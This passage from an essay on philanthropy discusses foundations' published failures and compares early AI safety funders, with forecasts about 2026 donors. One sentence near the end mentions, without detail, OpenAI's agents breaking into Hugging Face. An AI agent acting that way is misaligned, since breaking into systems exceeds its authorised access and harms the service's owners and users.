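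A foundation that explains a failure also gives critics more material than one that closes a programme quietly. When Hewlett ended its Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, a $12 million effort to make donors rely more on evidence, it released some of the evaluations behind the decision. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute used them to criticise the foundation. He noted that Hewlett had kept going after a discouraging study in 2010, then cited the same study when it gave up in 2014. He also complained that it had heavily redacted another evaluation.

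Honesty can backfire even without a hostile critic. In 2021 GiveWell told donors that it expected to hold back about $110 million because it was raising money faster than it could find good grants. The forecast was far too high, and many donors kept believing that GiveWell had more money than it could use. GiveWell thinks it raised less as a result.

Moskovitz chose to be less legible to reduce his "attack surface". The attacks he had in mind came from effective altruists, whose attitude he summed up as "give an inch, fight a mile". The people who read a funder's reasoning most closely are often those who most want to change its mind. Others in the discussion wanted him to say more, and one found his comments a lot more informative than a general blog post he had linked to. Another felt that Open Philanthropy's statements, though true, had become carefully crafted to be defensible. Both sides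 had a point, but attacks make a funder's statements more guarded, which makes readers suspicious.

Most foundations avoid this problem by publishing little. Remaley searched the websites of 21 large foundations that should have been unusually open, since they supported research on effective philanthropy. Few made it easy to learn from their disappointing projects.

Secrecy doesn't seem to make foundations take more risks. The Atlantic Philanthropies gave anonymously until 1997, and much of its early money went to universities. It made some of its most political grants, including more than $25 million for a campaign for American health reform, about a decade after it went public. But Katharine McCormick funded research on the contraceptive pill without having to publish her reasons. A funder can take risks whether or not it explains them, as long as the people who decide are willing to. If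 officers are afraid of what will be published, a foundation can keep its internal and public write-ups separate, as Open Philanthropy did, or wait a few years before publishing.

### Failures that hurt nobody

Nonprofit Quarterly argued in 2011 that foundations discussing their failures often choose programmes that fell only slightly short or were really small successes. It also criticised Hewlett for suggesting that the Bay Area neighbourhoods had not been ready for its help, which shifted part of the blame to their residents.

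The failures that foundations admit in public can be minor. At one of the Hewlett Foundation's annual discussions of failure, the grants management team presented its attempt to simplify the due dates for grantees' reports. The team had dropped the change because staff disagreed about it. Hewlett published the story as a lesson in how to make decisions. It may be one, but people outside the foundation had little reason to mind the failure.

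Foundations have a decent reason to pick such examples. Naming a failed grant usually means naming the grantee, and other funders may then stay away from it. Brest said he was more comfortable discussing his own mistakes than someone else's. So even a president with nothing to hide will find it easiest to publish a failure that embarrasses only the foundation. The charge also doesn't fit every case, since neither GiveWell's account of its founders' deception nor Hewlett's report on the neighbourhoods was harmless.

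The Northwest Area Foundation acknowledged that the design of its anti-poverty programme was flawed. It had set up new organisations instead of working with existing ones, which disrupted local communities and led to protests. One person surveyed by Nonprofit Quarterly called the programme a "$100 million mistake". The foundation went back to funding "existing proven and promising organizations" and promised to weigh risk in every decision without avoiding risks worth taking. Its new grants were probably safer, which was a reasonable change after the harm the programme had done.

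## Early AI safety funders compared

Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy all funded AI safety work when few others would. In each case the money came from a living donor. That fits the structural explanation, which holds that a funder's willingness to make unconventional grants depends on who controls the money, how many people must agree, how long the funder plans to last and how openly it works. But the Leverhulme Trust, a British endowment whose donor died in 1925, also funded the study of AI. Its grant was larger than the first gift from any of the four and came only four months after Open Philanthropy's.

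| Funder | Source of money | Living donor | Staff involved | Time horizon | Openness | First gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | PayPal and investments | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Public fundraising challenges | Up to $100,000 in matching money, 2005–06 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, later also cryptocurrency | Yes | None at first | Wants to spend before AI can make money meaningless | Talks, later yearly totals | $5,000, about 2009 |
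| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | Yes | Volunteers at the institute that ran the programme | Three years for the first $6 million | The institute published the winners | $10 million, January 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | Facebook | Yes | One program officer, an adviser and some colleagues | The donors' lifetimes | Published reasons, doubts and a later review | $1,186,000, August 2015 |
| Leverhulme Trust | Soap | No | Permanent staff and a board | No end date | The university announced the grant | £10 million, December 2015 |

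### How the four began

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the earliest of these funders. He supported the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he matched donations up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006. He backed a $400,000 matching challenge the next year, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000.

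The first of these counts as an AI safety grant partly in hindsight. Until 2006 the institute's official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant the machine wouldn't wipe people out, so safety was part of the plan, but Thiel was also paying people who wanted to build it.

Tallinn came across an essay by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and spent most of a year reading everything else Yudkowsky had written. Then the two met in a Californian café and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*

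In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, Tallinn said he gave seed money to smart people who wanted to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and gave more if they stayed and became productive. By then he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. This is a cheap way to take risks, because a donor who starts with $5,000 can afford to be wrong many times.

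Musk's first gift, $10 million promised to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, was a hundred times the size of Thiel's. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) says the money was for a global programme to keep AI beneficial. The institute, a nonprofit run by volunteers, invited proposals and received nearly 300.

Open Philanthropy explained that the gift's rules limited the first round to $6 million, spent at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use some of the first year's money and leave the matching money for the second and third years unclaimed. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that more of the good proposals could be funded, which also made shorter projects easier to fit in. It warned that the research might not contribute anything useful to AI safety.

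A living donor funded this programme, but a panel chose the 37 winners, much as a government science agency would. Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who now runs Anthropic, still influenced the results by arguing for 11 proposals that would probably have been dropped after the first round. Ten of them went through and four won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). In the same review, the program officer Howie Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

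### The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million

The Leverhulme Trust's money came from William Lever, a soap manufacturer who died 90 years before the trust began funding AI work. In December 2015 it gave Cambridge £10 million for a centre on the opportunities and challenges of AI (University of Cambridge, 2015). *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes a ten-year centre with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

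The framing probably helped. The university's announcement did raise the strange-sounding possibility of human-level AI within the century, and of machines that might then become far more intelligent than people, but it mentioned opportunities as well as dangers. The applicants were also well-known academics, so a trustee who didn't believe in superintelligence could still think Cambridge was a respectable place to study it.

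In 2012 Tallinn put close to $200,000 into co-founding Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Much of the work on the proposal took place there, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded CSER and then led the new centre, had heard the arguments about AI many times. Tallinn recalled that Price's view changed when he met someone known for practical work in software who took them seriously.

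CSER also worked on climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Tallinn told Popular Science that these subjects were "really just gateway drugs" that would draw people in and persuade them to stay for AI. He lent his reputation to odd ideas so that others could safely take them up, whereas foundations usually try to protect their reputations from odd grantees.

An endowment with no living donor could fund AI safety by 2015, but it probably would not have done so without Tallinn's earlier money.

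By then the two kinds of funder were also supporting the same people. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, led one of the 37 projects in the Musk programme and took part in the Leverhulme centre. The next year Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million towards a centre he was starting. Inside Philanthropy's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among the new centre's other funders.

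### The 2017 fund for AI ethics

In January 2017 a group of funders set up the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the money was meant to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. The fund's first $7.6 million went to nine organisations. This round covered media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to the Knight Foundation's president, quoted by MIT Media Lab.

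These subjects are much easier to explain to a board than superintelligence. Anyone can see why it matters if software gives a judge bad advice about a defendant. The choice of subjects can't be attributed mainly to cautious old foundations, because most of the money came from living people. GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, gave $10 million each. The investor James Pallotta gave $1 million. Together they gave $21 million, or 78 percent of the total. The Knight and Hewlett foundations, whose founders were dead, gave the other $6 million.

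Hoffman and Omidyar could have paid for research on superintelligence without anyone else's approval, but they chose to use this fund for other work. The donors may have thought present harms mattered more than remote catastrophes, a common view that need not reflect timidity.

Leverhulme's trustees accepted the strange topic when it was presented in a respectable way, while the ethics fund mostly chose other topics.

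### The case for structure

Nearly ten years passed between Thiel's first gift and Leverhulme's. During that time, AI safety was hard to defend to a committee, so a donor who could write a cheque after a long conversation had an advantage.

Open Philanthropy also made its first AI grants before it had fully worked out its case. It had published an explanation of why AI might be dangerous, but it didn't start a team to investigate and document the beliefs behind its AI work until around 2019. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who distrusted the staff could follow it and say where it went wrong. A foundation that required such documentation before its first grant would have waited at least four more years.

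How much it means that all four early funders had living donors depends on the comparison group. In Ostrower's survey, a little under a quarter of private foundations with staff had a living donor. If structure made no difference, four funders drawn at random from that group would all have living donors less than once in 250 times. But Tallinn and Musk were individuals, not foundations, and individuals in the United States give more than three times as much as foundations do. About 77 percent of the money given by the two groups combined comes from living people, so four funders drawn in proportion to that money would all have living donors about 35 percent of the time. Both calculations also assume that the four funders chose independently, but Open Philanthropy's first grant topped up Musk's.

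Structure clearly wasn't enough on its own. Ostrower's survey covered about 200 foundations with living donors, and there are many thousands of small family foundations without staff. If freedom from superiors led naturally to AI safety, the field would have had plenty of money by 2010. Instead, GiveWell (2011) spoke to a Singularity Institute that paid its best-known researcher $80,000 a year and gave its fellows room, board and in some cases $1,500 a month. Even now MIRI names only 12 contributors who have given $500,000 or more, and four of those are organisations that distribute money from others. (Donors who don't want recognition aren't on the list.)

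A small staff could approve a proposal more easily once someone had read it, but having few people to read proposals could also hold grants back. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited this work too much for a year or two, and that hiring them was hard. But when his team looked for excellent projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were ready for funding.

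### Beliefs that came before the structure

Perhaps unusual people tend both to make unusual grants and to prefer giving without a large bureaucracy. In that case the lack of bureaucracy doesn't cause the unusual grants, and a conventional donor who copied the structure would still fund conventional projects such as hospital wings.

Thiel would probably have funded strange projects under almost any arrangement that left him in charge. A biography of him from SMU, a university in Texas, lists the Singularity Institute alongside research on longer lives, work on the philosopher René Girard, and the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities at sea.

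Tallinn read Yudkowsky, became convinced, and gave money for most of a decade before looking for an institution. In 2018 he said he was working with a Berkeley nonprofit to "institutionalize" himself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process came later.

Tallinn's fear of AI led him to set a deadline for his giving, as well as to choose his cause. He thought there was a very significant chance that the human economy wouldn't survive human-level AI, so he saw no sense in being richest when money stopped mattering. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge, which for 2024 meant giving at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. That price was $2,100, so he had to give at least $42 million. He gave $51 million (Tallinn, 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*).

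At Open Philanthropy, the structure came before the belief. Tuna and Moskovitz set up Good Ventures before they had chosen a cause, and AI became a priority only in March 2015. The structure left room for a belief that nobody there had started with, so of the four cases, this one best supports the structural explanation.

This is only one case, and the couple weren't typical donors, since most rich people who start a foundation don't ask strangers to research which cause they should care about. The structure had also existed for four years before the first AI grant, so something else must have changed the staff's minds.

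### Meeting the people with the ideas

Personal contact may well explain why Thiel was an early funder of AI safety. He advised the Singularity Institute, and Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party he held at his San Francisco house to launch its second annual conference. On a 2009 panel with Yudkowsky, he said that once he had heard about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", according to The New Atlantis.

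When Musk made his gift, he was already an adviser to CSER and had just attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico (CSER, 2015). According to Fortune (2020), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's views on superintelligent machines had also influenced him. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that Open Philanthropy's choice of causes depended partly on whom it could hire. Leverhulme's trustees heard about the subject from academics who had heard about it from Tallinn.

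Musk's public reason was fairly conventional, and a program officer could have given it to a foundation's board. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. By January 2015 many researchers had signed an open letter on the subject, so his grant had more public support from experts than Thiel's had.

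Contact doesn't convince everyone, however. In 2010 Thiel invited wealthy people from Silicon Valley to hear about eight unusual groups, including the Singularity Institute, and offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per group. An Xconomy reporter guessed in *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* that about 200 people came. If each had given the institute the full $1,000, it would have received $200,000 from the guests and another $200,000 from Thiel. Even that would have been a small sum for people that wealthy. GiveWell's staff interviewed the institute in February 2011, but Open Philanthropy gave it nothing until 2016. Hoffman had worked with Thiel at PayPal, but he still chose to fund AI ethics in 2017.

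Grants may depend on both contact and structure. Suppose hearing the case convinces one person in 20. Of 200 living donors who hear it, ten will give. Ten of 200 program officers will also be convinced, but each must then persuade a director and a board. If the director and the board each have a 30 percent chance of agreeing, about one grant will follow. But a living donor who never hears the case won't give, even though he doesn't need anyone else's approval.

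This would explain why most living donors ignored AI safety and why endowed foundations were even slower to fund it. It seems the most plausible reading of the early cases, though a two-part explanation is easy to fit to so few funders.

### The funders nobody remembers

We discuss Thiel as an early funder of AI safety because AI turned out to matter. The other groups at his 2010 event included the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities, and the SENS Foundation, which studies ageing. If seasteading had transformed the world and AI had stalled, we would be testing theories of philanthropy on the first funders of seasteading instead.

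That should make us doubt claims about the early donors' foresight. It matters less for the structural explanation, because a gift to seasteading is unconventional whether or not it succeeds, so Thiel's failures would count as evidence just as much as his successes.

The bigger problem is that people may have forgotten the endowed foundations whose risky grants failed. Some endowed foundations certainly took risks. Rockefeller Foundation money, for example, first reached Kinsey through a committee in 1941, four years after John D. Rockefeller died. A few similar examples from the 2000s would considerably weaken the link between strange grants and living donors.

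A researcher could test the structural explanation by taking a list of odd research topics from a book or magazine published in 2005, before anyone knew which would matter, and finding out who paid for each. If living donors funded most of them and endowed foundations hardly any, the explanation would look much stronger than it does from AI alone.

### Resolution's $160 million

AI safety is no longer a strange cause in 2026. In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute launched a fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. It has announced 60 grants and, with its partners, £27 million of support. Politicians who must win elections now fund work that only a few private donors would support in 2009. A funder can therefore give to AI safety today without being especially bold, so we have to judge its boldness by how it gives.

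In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that Pirate Wires (2026) describes as only a month old, although it had absorbed the older research group Timaeus. That is about ten times the total MIRI has received from Open Philanthropy. Resolution's base grant is $108 million, and it will get the other $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. It started with no other funder, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

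Coefficient Giving still gets most of its money from living donors, so the grant fits the structural explanation in that respect. But the organisation is now much larger than when it sent Lempel to read applications in 2015, and it has other donors to satisfy, yet it still moved quickly. If a small staff were essential, we would expect a slower decision or a smaller first grant.

Resolution has no other large funder whose support might reassure others, which may be better evidence of willingness to take risks than the speed of funding. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders to start new AI safety projects, while most foundations wait for an organisation with a track record.

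The structural explanation would be weaker if an endowed foundation with no living donor made a grant of similar size to a similarly new group. It would also be weaker if Coefficient Giving kept making unusual grants at the same rate after other donors came to supply most of its money, up from about a fifth in 2025. That would suggest Tuna and Moskovitz's control matters less than it now seems to, while an end to those grants would suggest it matters more.

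### Humanity AI

Humanity AI (2026) is a $500 million, five-year coalition whose ten founding partners include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations. In September it offered $10 million to community-led projects on education, on jobs and the economy, and on the humanities, arts and culture. It especially wanted applicants who had never thought of themselves as having a role in AI.

These are large sums for a new subject, so established foundations can evidently fund one when they want to. They have again chosen projects whose effects people can see in a classroom or at work. Some of the projects could easily fail, and grants that challenge powerful companies may bring the foundations political trouble, but a trustee can explain any of them to a layperson.

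At least three of the coalition's partners, Omidyar Network, the Kapor Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment, have living donors, so the coalition isn't a pure test of how old endowments behave. Omidyar Network also backed the 2017 ethics fund, so its donor has preferred the same kind of work for nine years without any board forcing him to. This is some evidence that funders' beliefs explain their choices better than their structure does.

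The coalition's choices support the structural explanation only if some partners wanted to fund research on, say, losing control of very capable AI, but dropped the idea because it would sound odd. Nobody outside the coalition knows whether that happened. If the coalition does start funding such research, it will be harder to argue that the research depends on living donors for funding.

### New donors from AI companies

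Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, KQED reports. The company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, which would be worth about $75 billion at that price, in addition to what its co-founders have promised to give. Two of the co-founders, Amodei and Jared Kaplan, were already discussing which causes do the most good when they shared a car as doctoral students.

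These donors are alive, mostly new to large-scale giving, and have spent years among people who worry about AI. Heavy funding of AI safety would fit all the explanations, so their other grants will tell us more. A donor who can take risks because of how their giving is structured should also make unusual grants in medicine or global poverty. One influenced mainly by people talking about AI may fund bold research in that field but choose safe, familiar charities elsewhere.

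Donors with most of their wealth in Anthropic shares also have a reason for caution that Tallinn didn't have when he wrote his first cheque. They may hesitate to fund a group that could embarrass Anthropic, even with no board to stop them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly rises and falls with the value of those companies. Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If many donors with Anthropic shares avoid such grants, having a living donor does less to overcome caution than the early cases suggest.

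The OpenAI Foundation will be a useful comparison because it has great wealth from AI and plenty of contact with the field, but is controlled by a board that no single living donor can overrule. If its grants are as strange as Coefficient Giving's, contact with the ideas probably matters more than who owns the money.

Anthropic's co-founders may offer the nearest thing to an experiment on how a funder's structure affects its willingness to make risky grants. They share much of the same history and the source of their wealth, but they may not all give in the same way. One might hire a large staff and appoint a board, while another gives a few friends budgets to spend. Because they will choose their own arrangements, the boldest may simply pick the loosest one, which would make the effect of the structure hard to isolate. It would still be worth asking each of them, before they choose, which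 of twenty unusual proposals they would fund, and checking five years later how many similar proposals got any money.
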